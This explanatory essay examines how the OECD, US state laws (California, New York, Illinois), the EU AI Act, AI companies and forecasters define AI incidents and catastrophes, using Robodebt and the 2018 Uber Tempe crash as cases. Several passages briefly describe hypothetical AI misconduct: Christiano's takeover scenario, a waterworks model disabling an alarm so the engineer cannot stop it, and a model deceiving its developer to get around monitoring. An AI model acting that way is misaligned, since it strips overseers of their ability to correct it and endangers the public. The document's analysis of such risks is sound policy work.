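# Harms blamed on AI, and what would count as an AI catastrophe

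## What counts as an AI incident, a disaster and a cause

An AI accident, in the everyday sense, happens when software gets something wrong and somebody gets hurt or loses money. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) illustrates an AI system directly causing harm with a self-driving car that misreads a road signal and hits another car. In such a crash, the damage is local, investigators can take the car apart, and the manufacturer can change the software.

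Paul Christiano used "AI accident" in a different sense in November 2026. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible. He later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a Toronto lecture, published as a transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he told his audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". He meant a takeover in which AI systems pursuing goals would run affairs on Earth as humans do now, and nobody, including the US president, could stop them any more than a private citizen can stop the US military.

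Christiano thinks the risk of this is high within three years, and about even if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He also said that any such figure is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or class of comparable past events supports it. His own overall estimate seems to be lower than even odds. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish news article, reports that in September he estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. His sentence about causes of death could be true even if the odds were below one half, since AI would only have to kill more of that audience than heart disease or cancer. But the takeover would have to be deadly, and Christiano allows that people might survive one. The researcher Gary Marcus, by contrast, expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons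 and disinformation but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, according to an earlier interview cited in Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

People now blame AI for deaths, outages, frauds and break-ins. These harms are more serious than a dented car and less serious than the end of human rule, but the word "accident" doesn't help much in sorting them.

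### The OECD's scale

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published an official vocabulary for AI incidents in May 2024. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and begins by distinguishing harm that has happened from harm that could happen.

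An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

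The OECD defines AI incidents broadly. Health includes mental health, harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, and "use" includes deliberate misuse. A model can cause an incident before anyone uses it if its developer breaks copyright law in training it.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

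Suppose a town lets an AI system set the dose of chlorine in its drinking water, and the system misreads a sensor and orders ten times the normal amount. If an engineer notices and shuts a valve before any of the water leaves the plant, the event is an AI hazard. If the water reaches a few streets and gives thirty people burning throats, the event is an AI incident. If one of the thirty dies, it is a serious incident. If the whole town loses its water for weeks, the hospital is overwhelmed and the town needs tankers and doctors from elsewhere, the event is an AI disaster.

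The software makes the same mistake in all four versions. The event moves up the scale because the engineer was asleep, the water got further, or the town had no spare supply. The scale therefore grades consequences, and a high grade doesn't show that the AI failed in an especially alarming way. The top step also depends on the resources of the place affected. A poisoning that overwhelms a small town might barely strain a city of five million, so an event in the city could kill more people and still be classed as only a serious incident.

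Perset and Aranda set no numerical thresholds for seriousness. They call it highly context-dependent, allow each jurisdiction to define it differently, and say that its assessment is "left for further discussion". OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short companion piece, presents this looseness as a deliberate way to give regulators common reference points while leaving each country free to decide which events to deal with. This flexibility was probably necessary to get the member countries to agree, but it means that two governments can accept the same definition of a serious incident and then disagree about most of the actual cases. Some laws and companies do set thresholds in deaths or dollars, but those thresholds differ.

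Not everyone uses "incident" as the OECD does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) applies the word to events that "did or could have caused harm". Under that definition, the engineer's lucky catch at the waterworks is an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. The wider definition is useful because people can learn from reports of near misses before anyone gets hurt. But it also produces a higher count of incidents than the OECD's definition, even if the world is no more dangerous.

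### Size, contribution and autonomy

A scale of consequences leaves out much of what people want to know when they hear that AI "was involved" in a death. It helps to ask separately how large the harm was, how much the AI contributed to it, and how far the system acted without human direction.

The size of a harm, the AI's share in causing it, and how closely a person directed the AI can vary independently, even among events that a headline writer could call AI disasters. If a swindler has a chatbot polish his emails and ruins a thousand pensioners, the harm is large, but the AI contributed little and a person directed every step. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with software tools and little step-by-step direction. If an agent spends a night deleting the wrong files from a test server, it acted alone and caused all of the damage, but restoring the backups takes only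 a morning.

The OECD's reporting form, which Perset and colleagues published in 2025, has 29 fields, including separate ones for severity, how the AI system relates to the incident, and the system's highest level of autonomy. The severity field lists the steps of the 2024 scale without thresholds, so the person filing the report picks the one that seems right. The autonomy levels run from mere support for a human, through "human-in-the-loop" (usually, a person approves each action) and "human-on-the-loop" (a person watches and can step in), to "human-out-of-the-loop".

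Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory. They include severity and the link to the AI, but not the number of deaths, the money lost or the level of autonomy. A reporter can therefore submit a valid form on a fatal incident without entering how many people died or whether anybody was supervising the machine. The OECD sensibly kept the mandatory part short to make reporting easier, but the data may be least complete on the level of autonomy, which distinguishes the car crash from Christiano's takeover.

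### But-for cause and material contribution

Contribution is the hardest of the three to judge. Perset and colleagues list six ways in which an AI system can relate to an incident. They class three as direct: the system was the primary cause, played a secondary part, or failed to act when it should have, as when a fraud detector lets a suspicious payment through. The other three are indirect: people relied on the system too much or misused it, people made errors in building or running it, or the system worked as intended but broke the law. People reporting an incident may select all that apply.

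The OECD's labels for how an AI system is linked to a harm are useful, but they come with no method for choosing among them. In one OECD example, a diagnostic tool suggests a wrong treatment and the physician accepts it. The OECD's form lists this as overreliance, an indirect link. But the form's description of a direct cause includes an "erroneous output", and a wrong suggestion is surely one, so the hospital and the software company would presumably classify the incident differently.

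Courts have had to settle such arguments for much longer, and they usually begin with the but-for test. A factor is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. At the waterworks, nobody would have fallen ill without the AI's wrong order, so the order is a but-for cause. But so are the faulty reading of the sensor, the engineer's nap and the council's decision to buy the system, and the test does not rank them.

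The but-for test can also rule out every cause. Suppose that on the night the AI orders too much chlorine, a worker independently tips a whole drum of it into the same tank by mistake, and thirty people in the town fall ill. Either error alone would have poisoned them, so removing just one would not have prevented the illness. Taken literally, the test therefore counts neither error as a cause.

The test of material contribution deals with this case by counting a factor as a cause if it added substantially to the harm, even if it was not the only cause. Both errors did, so both count. This standard is vaguer because somebody has to decide what is substantial, and legal systems differ on where they draw the line and on when they allow the test at all. A defendant whose chatbot supplied one paragraph of a long fraudulent letter will say that the paragraph was trivial, and no calculation can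 settle whether it was.

"Without the AI" can mean that the AI is replaced by one that works, or that there is no AI at all. The fraud detector's failure to catch a payment is a but-for cause of the loss when compared with a working detector, but not when compared with having no detector, since the money would have gone anyway. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first matters to a customer who paid for a working detector, and the second should matter to a government wondering whether AI makes banking more dangerous.

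Attribution is the judgement that a particular system, person or organisation caused a harm. It requires evidence of what the AI system did, not just proof that it was present, and a stated view of what would have happened otherwise.

### Robodebt, and whether it was AI at all

All of this assumes that an AI system was involved. That can be in doubt even when a computer clearly contributed to enormous harm, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019.

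The Department of Human Services wanted to find people it had overpaid in welfare. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The department's scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly figure, according to *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, an article from ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. If that figure differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

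A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and live on benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting zero income each time. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program treats her as having hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and she gets a demand for money she does not owe. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, explains that averaging assumes steady earnings all year. It suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

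A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on Australia's Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. It also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The scheme lost money, costing the government A$565.195 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), a commentary on the Commission's report.

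Other counts differ. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The gap between 433,000 and 526,000 may come from counting debts in one case and notices in the other. TRT World's statement that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion looks like a mistake. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* describes the same sum as debts "cancelled and refunded", which fits the estimate in *Accountability and justice* much better. A further settlement of A$475 million in 2025 brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion.

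If Robodebt was an AI event, the suicides alone make it a serious incident on the OECD's scale. Whether it was also a disaster is debatable. The Australian state could pay the bill, but the scheme certainly disrupted the lives of welfare recipients, who count as a community under the OECD's notes because they share a characteristic. The system also had high autonomy, since it sent out demands with little or no human oversight. A clerk could have made the same mistake, but would hardly have made it half a million times. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

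But dividing by 26 is arithmetic. Officials wrote the rule, and the program did not learn it from data or work out anything for itself. A definition of AI wide enough to cover it would cover most payroll software. When the report came out, RMIT University's press notice, *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, still offered journalists "experts in AI bias". The legal scholar Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, more precisely calls the scheme a disaster of automated decision-making, a category that includes simple rules as well as AI. There is also a strong case for blaming the people involved, because the Commissioner wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light.

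For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether Robodebt counts as AI. A trained model that produced the same false debts would have hurt the same people. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) accordingly proposes remedies for automated decisions in general: a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, algorithms open to independent experts, and a body with power to audit. But the distinction matters when estimating how dangerous AI is. Robodebt is good evidence of what careless automation can do when a government doesn't want to hear about the law, and counting it as an AI harm would add several hundred thousand victims to the total.

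## How laws, companies and forecasters define a catastrophe

Robodebt would fall outside the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on catastrophic risks from AI. All three cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), while Robodebt used simple arithmetic, dividing a salary by 26. The laws also require the harm to come from a single incident, whereas the Australian government issued false debts over four years.

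California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict 2024 bill, then signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since copied its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, so any gap in that definition now affects all three states.

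### California's definition, clause by clause

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" rather than a catastrophe. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The outcome must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

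- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition determines what companies must plan for and report, but it doesn't require anyone to pay compensation. Frontier model developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All frontier model developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

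The casualty threshold is 51, and deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The legislators didn't define "serious injury", but they defined property as tangible or intangible, so stolen money and destroyed data presumably count towards the $1 billion. It is less clear whether lost wages and sales count. If a computer failure stops half the country's shops from trading for a week, the economy may lose many billions with very little damage to property.

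The word "foreseeable" could also cause trouble. If a model causes 500 deaths in a way that no expert had imagined, its developer can argue that there was never a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because nobody could have foreseen the deaths. This defence would probably fail for the most discussed dangers, since legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the opening findings of SB 53.

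The phrase "single incident" has no definition either. Suppose a company sends one faulty update to 60 machines, and they all fail the same night in different towns. This could count as one incident, because there was one update, or as 60, because there were 60 failures. A similar question arose in insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether two planes hitting two towers made one "occurrence" or two, and juries gave different answers for different policies.

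The material-contribution test covers how the developer stored the model as well as how it released it. If thieves copy a model from a badly guarded server and use it to make a weapon, the developer's storage of the model may have contributed materially to the deaths even though the company never sold it. The test also suits weapons cases better than a but-for test would. A terrorist group with a trained chemist might have succeeded without the model, only more slowly. The model would then not be a but-for cause of the attack, but it could still have contributed materially. Judges will have to decide how much help is material, and they have no AI cases to go by yet.

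The list of conduct treats human involvement inconsistently. A model's help with a weapons project counts even if a person directs every step, but for cyberattacks and other crimes, the model must act without meaningful supervision. So if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital network, approving each command himself, and 60 patients die, the event doesn't meet the definition. The same attack, with the same deaths, would meet it if he had told an AI agent to make money and the agent had attacked the hospital unsupervised. The legislators presumably wanted to target dangers that are new with AI, and human hackers are not new.

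SB 53 then excludes three sources of harm. Two of them are the lawful activity of the federal government, so deaths from a lawful American military operation don't count, however many there are, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. The software exclusion adds little to the main test.

The remaining exclusion is for information that anyone can get "in a substantially similar form" from somewhere other than an AI model. It prevents a company from becoming responsible for the contents of a chemistry textbook. It will also be the first defense a company's lawyers raise after a chemical attack. If answering the attacker's questions took facts scattered across 40 published papers, they'll say that all the facts were public. The state will reply that the model, unlike a library, assembled the facts, corrected the attacker's mistakes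 and told him what to do next. The state seems to have the better argument, because the exclusion covers information, while the listed conduct is expert-level assistance, and an expert is useful largely because he knows which public information matters.

### An accident at the waterworks

The most surprising gap in California's definition is that it can exclude ordinary accidents. Suppose a frontier model controls the chlorine at the waterworks from the previous section, which serves a city of a million people. The model misreads a sensor while the engineer sleeps, and 60 people die. The death toll is high enough, the deaths came from a single incident, and the model's error contributed materially to them. But the model did not help anyone make a weapon, and it hardly evaded anyone's control, since it made the mistake while doing its assigned job. The incident could still qualify under the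 definition's list of crimes, which includes murder and assault but not manslaughter. Murder in California generally requires malice, which can include a conscious disregard for human life, and assault requires a deliberate act. A human engineer who misread a gauge would be guilty of neither, although a prosecutor might charge him with manslaughter.

Read literally, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover an AI mistake that kills 60 people. This exclusion is defensible, because product-safety law, negligence claims and water regulators already deal with faulty control systems, and the legislators may have wanted to limit SB 53 to dangers that those don't cover. Still, most people would readily call the poisoning an AI catastrophe.

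The result would be different if the water company had told the model to keep the plant running without interruption, and the model had disabled the alarm that would have let the engineer stop it. The model would then arguably have evaded its user's control, and the same 60 deaths would fall within the definition. Investigators would need the model's records to tell which version had happened, because the bodies and water samples would be identical in both.

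Or suppose that a person who hated the city asked the model how to poison the water supply. A cyberattack under that person's direction would not qualify. But chlorine has been used as a chemical weapon, and the state could argue that the model gave expert-level help in releasing one. The company would answer that chlorine in a water tank is a cleaning product. All three versions kill the same number of people in the same night, so the thresholds of $1 billion and more than 50 deaths don't determine which of them count.

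SB 53 also has a lower tier. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The term also covers loss of control of a frontier model, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), if the result is death or bodily injury to at least one person. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

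The state could record the city's poisoning as a "loss of control", a term SB 53 doesn't define. A regulator could argue that the model was out of control because it gave deadly orders while nobody was awake to stop them, but the developer could argue that the water company had control throughout and failed to use it.

### New York and Illinois

An amendment to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act replaced the act's original term for large-scale harm with California's "catastrophic risk" and revised the language to specify a single incident, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

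The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thresholds, conduct and exclusions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also finds that the two laws share one definition. But New York gives developers much less time to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that one has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has.

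Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds, conduct, exclusions and 72-hour limit. From 2028, large developers must also publish safety frameworks and pay for independent annual audits, which California and New York don't require in the same form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) rightly calls the definition virtually identical to the other two, but its summary includes "fraud" among the listed crimes, where the Act has only theft, "including theft by false pretense". An AI agent that tricks people out of their savings would be covered under either wording. If an agent forged safety certificates without taking anyone's property, that would be fraud in the ordinary sense but not theft under the Act.

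Because the three states agree, companies only have to assess one kind of catastrophe for all three governments. Two of the states took the figure of 50 deaths from the third, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the number is right.

### One death in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has no legal category called a catastrophe. Its closest term for harm that has already happened is "serious incident", defined in paragraph 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*. The definition closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, and a single death is enough to meet it. Unlike the OECD's, it leaves out harm to communities and doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but didn't change this paragraph, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

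The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the duty to report serious incidents, provides a method for judging causes, which the OECD's form lacks. It applies the but-for test to the harm "in its concrete form" and requires only a probable answer. That wording makes the test easier to pass. If a patient would have died of cancer within a year but dies tonight because software set the wrong drug dose, the software caused tonight's death. The wording may also help with the two simultaneous poisonings in the previous section. If the double dose of chlorine made people sicker than either dose alone would have, it took both errors to make them that sick, so both count as causes.

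Indirect causes also qualify, such as a misread scan that leads a physician to choose the wrong treatment. But the draft covers only harm that occurs when people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, which excludes harm from unexpected misuse and unexpected user errors. At the waterworks, the supplier would call the engineer's falling asleep an unexpected error. The city would rightly say that an engineer who watches a machine do his job for 300 nights is bound to fall asleep on one of them.

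The other thresholds are also far below California's. Under the draft guidance, property damage counts if it stops a thing from serving its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price, so a wrecked delivery van could qualify. The Commission would set a higher bar for breaches of fundamental rights than the Act's wording suggests, counting only significant interference on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods.

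The reporting duty in Article 73, however, covers only systems the law lists as "high-risk", such as AI used as a safety component in water supply. A separate article deals with the most powerful general-purpose models. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The misread scan, the Commission's example of an indirect cause, might therefore never be reported under this article, although medical-device law has its own reporting rules.

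A company normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The threshold for reporting is low because the European Commission wants the reports partly as an early warning, so that authorities can notice harmful patterns. Reports only of events with more than 50 deaths would give little early warning. California's legislators set a higher threshold because they were asking a handful of very large companies to plan against the worst outcomes, and a planning exercise that included every damaged vehicle would be useless.

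### Companies and forecasters

AI companies set their own thresholds well before any state did, and set them much higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. It added that the model had to cause the devastation directly and that the devastation would not have occurred without it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2023 wording doesn't show what the company promises today.

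These definitions differ from California's in how they treat causation and economic loss, as well as in their thresholds. Anthropic's original test required both a direct cause and a but-for cause, which would exclude a model that only sped up a competent terrorist. OpenAI counted economic damage, which includes the lost wages and sales that SB 53 may leave out. If an attack killed 900 people, the death toll would be eighteen times California's threshold but still below OpenAI's.

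Companies, however, use their thresholds before any harm occurs. They ask which abilities in a model could lead to harm on that scale, test for those abilities, and decide what protection the model needs before release. A high threshold keeps the testing focused on a few dangers, and a model able to help kill 10,000 people is usually able to help kill 60. But a company that tests only against its own definition could miss a model that is able to help kill 60 people but not 10,000. SB 53 partly fixes this problem by requiring large developers to address the state's definition in their published plans.

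Forecasters have set even higher thresholds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and people with good forecasting records estimated the odds of various disasters. For one question, they estimated how likely AI was to cause the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the humans alive at its start (now about 800 million people). Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, has asked whether the human population will fall by at least 10% in any five-year period before 2100 and, in a follow-up question, whether AI would be to blame.

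The two thresholds differ because Metaculus measures the net fall in population, which births partly offset, while the tournament counts deaths. About 130 million babies are born each year and about 60 million people die. For the population to fall by 800 million in five years while births continue as usual, more than 1.1 billion people would have to die on top of the normal deaths. A disaster that killed 900 million could therefore count in the tournament but not on Metaculus.

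The resulting probabilities cover only events that meet the forecasters' threshold. A 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe of this kind does not include the chance of an event that kills 50,000 people. Such an event would be among the worst industrial disasters in history, but its death toll would be less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

### Sixty deaths, together and apart

The definitions differ most clearly when the number of deaths stays the same. In one version of the waterworks example, a frontier model overdoses a city's water on a single night and kills 60 people. In the other, 60 small towns in several countries use the same product, and the same flaw kills one person in each town over a year. The table assumes that every law applies wherever the deaths happen.

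| Definition | 60 deaths in one event | 60 deaths in 60 events |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | High enough, but counts only if the model did something on the list, such as evading control | No, because each event is 50 deaths short |
| Critical safety incident (the same three states) | One if the model was out of control; probably none if it blundered | Sixty if the model was out of control; probably none if it blundered |
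| Serious incident (EU) | One | Sixty |
| Severe harm (OpenAI, April 2025) | No | No |
| Forecasters' 10% threshold | No | No |

Under California's main definition, a single disaster that kills 60 people is worse than 60 scattered deaths, while a count of serious incidents in the EU makes the scattered deaths look 60 times worse than the disaster. Neither is a sensible measure of how many people died. The EU count at least means that somebody hears about each death, provided the supplier connects it to the software. Suppliers are less likely to make that connection when the deaths happen in different places. Sixty people with the same symptoms in one hospital would quickly prompt an investigation. One old man with a damaged throat in a small town might be recorded as having a chest infection, and his doctor would have no reason to contact a doctor in another country.

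The reports would also be scattered, because Article 73 has the company report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If a flaw killed people in twelve countries, the reports would go to twelve authorities, and each might see only five cases.

In the three American states, if all 60 deaths came from plain blunders, the scattered version would probably produce no report at all.

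### Harm that accumulates

Critics object that any definition built around a single event will miss this kind of harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the most developed case, although it concerns threats to humanity's survival or future rather than harms on the scale of 60 deaths. Kasirzadeh argues that people usually picture such a threat as "decisive", with a superintelligent system doing something sudden from which humanity never recovers. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total.

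Kasirzadeh proposes a second, accumulative path, in which less severe harms, such as disinformation, the loss of privacy, biased decisions and economic disruption, build up over a long time. They interact and weaken society's ability to cope, until a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to greenhouse gases, because individually trivial emissions may add up to a significant total. The philosopher Adam Bales has made a related argument about polycrisis, a set of interacting crises that do more damage together than they would separately.

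Kasirzadeh is concerned with harms that weaken the things people rely on, rather than with the total number of deaths. Sixty independent poisonings in 60 towns are not an accumulative catastrophe in her sense, because none of them makes the next more likely or more deadly. Suppose instead that AI-written scams teach people to ignore official messages, and AI-made fake videos teach them to distrust the news. Then a river floods, the government tells everyone to leave, half the town stays at home, and 2,000 people drown. The flood is a single incident with far more than 50 deaths, but it does not involve a frontier model doing anything on California's list. The AI systems damaged people's trust years earlier, and nobody will be able to say what share of the 2,000 would have left if the scams had never happened. Dropping the words "single incident" from SB 53 would not make the law cover this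 case, because the list of conduct would still exclude it, and the material-contribution test might too.

Kasirzadeh's argument is more useful as a warning to researchers than as a legal definition. She writes that accumulating harms may cross critical thresholds, but leaves locating those thresholds to other work. A legislature can't require a company to report a decline in society's resilience. It could require companies to report the harms she thinks are accumulating, and some of the harms the EU counts as serious incidents are of this kind.

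A strong objection to the simpler demand, to add up the deaths, is that it would make every widely used technology a catastrophe. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so cars would pass California's threshold every 22 minutes. If a chatbot with 600 million users contributed materially to the death of one user in ten million each year, those 60 deaths would count as a catastrophe every year, even if the chatbot also persuaded thousands of people to see a doctor in time. A total grows with the number of users, so it can't show whether a product is dangerous relative to how many people use it. Judging that requires a rate and a comparison with what people would have done without the product.

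A reporting law triggered every 22 minutes would not help anyone find a new danger. That would be so even if, as defenders of aggregation could argue, 1.2 million deaths a year is a catastrophe and people have merely stopped calling it one.

The reply succeeds against adding up harms only when the threshold is low. The forecasters' questions already combine deaths over five years, whether or not they came from one event, and they avoid absurd results because their threshold is so high. Five years of road deaths come to about six million, less than 1% of that threshold.

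Another way is to restrict which harms may be combined, as the EU's AI Act does. One form of what it calls a "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states, where the cases share common features, occur at the same time and come from the same operator. If such a breach is also a serious incident, the company must report it within two days. The European Commission includes public health among these collective interests. So if the 60 poisoned towns are in three or more member states and the company's flaw breaks EU law, the deaths could be combined into one event with the two-day deadline. The road deaths would not be combined, because they involve thousands of drivers and dozens of manufacturers and have unrelated causes. Robodebt also had common features and a single operator, which sent half a million notices under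 one rule, but it happened in only one country.

This seems a better answer than either extreme, but it would be hard to apply to chatbots. The 60 waterworks ran the same faulty code on the same kind of sensor. A chatbot gives each user different words, so whether 60 bad conversations share one fault depends on how broadly someone describes the fault. "It told a sick man to stop taking his pills" is a narrow description, while "it agrees with people too readily" might cover all 60. In the Commission's draft, "at the same time" also means strictly simultaneous, which could exclude deaths spread over a year.

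From January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise each year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. This required review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

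## The Tempe car crash and AI-assisted military targeting

California's definition of catastrophic risk depends partly on whether a person was meaningfully supervising the AI. But a person at the controls can have a clear duty to step in and still supervise very little, as happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The same may have happened in Gaza and Iran, where officers used software to help choose targets and many more people died.

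### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo run by Uber's self-driving division hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. She died of her injuries. Rafaela Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. Uber's software was driving, and her job was to watch the road and take over if it made a mistake.

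The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car kept detailed records, so investigators could reconstruct the software's output to a tenth of a second. The sequence below follows the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

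| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Carried on at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Other", then a vehicle, then back and forth | Carried on |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Carried on |
| 1.5 | Unknown, not moving, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, on a collision course | Held back its brakes for one second |
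| 0.2 | A bicycle, too close to avoid | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0 | | Hit her at 39 mph |

Radar detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, and the car tracked her until it hit her, but the software failed to predict where she would go. *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software based this prediction on an object's type and recent positions, but discarded the tracking history each time it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg, who had been walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no previous positions. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", Fortune (2019) reported.

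Uber had also restricted the brakes. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Uber's software could brake hard, but only after waiting a second in case of a false alarm, and only if hard braking would prevent the collision. After that second, braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car slowed gently. A human driver who realises he is about to hit someone will brake anyway, because a slower collision is less likely to kill. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would, by rough arithmetic, have slowed the car to below 20 mph by the time it hit Herzberg.

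Uber said it kept emergency braking off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian*. The worry was reasonable, since a test car that brakes hard for things like plastic bags will cause crashes. Uber left emergencies to the operator instead, but the alarm gave Vasquez only a fifth of a second to react, less time than most people need to move a foot to a pedal.

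She could have had much longer to react if she had been watching the road. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The NTSB found that the phone was streaming a television talent show. She moved the steering wheel just before the impact and braked just after it.

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The detailed findings include the software's failure to classify Herzberg correctly, but the official statement of cause for the best-known death involving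 a self-driving car names only failures by people and organisations.

NTSB chose Vasquez as the main cause because she had the duty to prevent the crash. Everyone expected experimental software to make mistakes, and she was there to catch them. That choice doesn't measure how much the software contributed. A but-for test would identify several causes, since Herzberg would probably have lived if the software had recognised her, if Vasquez had looked up, or if Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking system on. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system working, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs.

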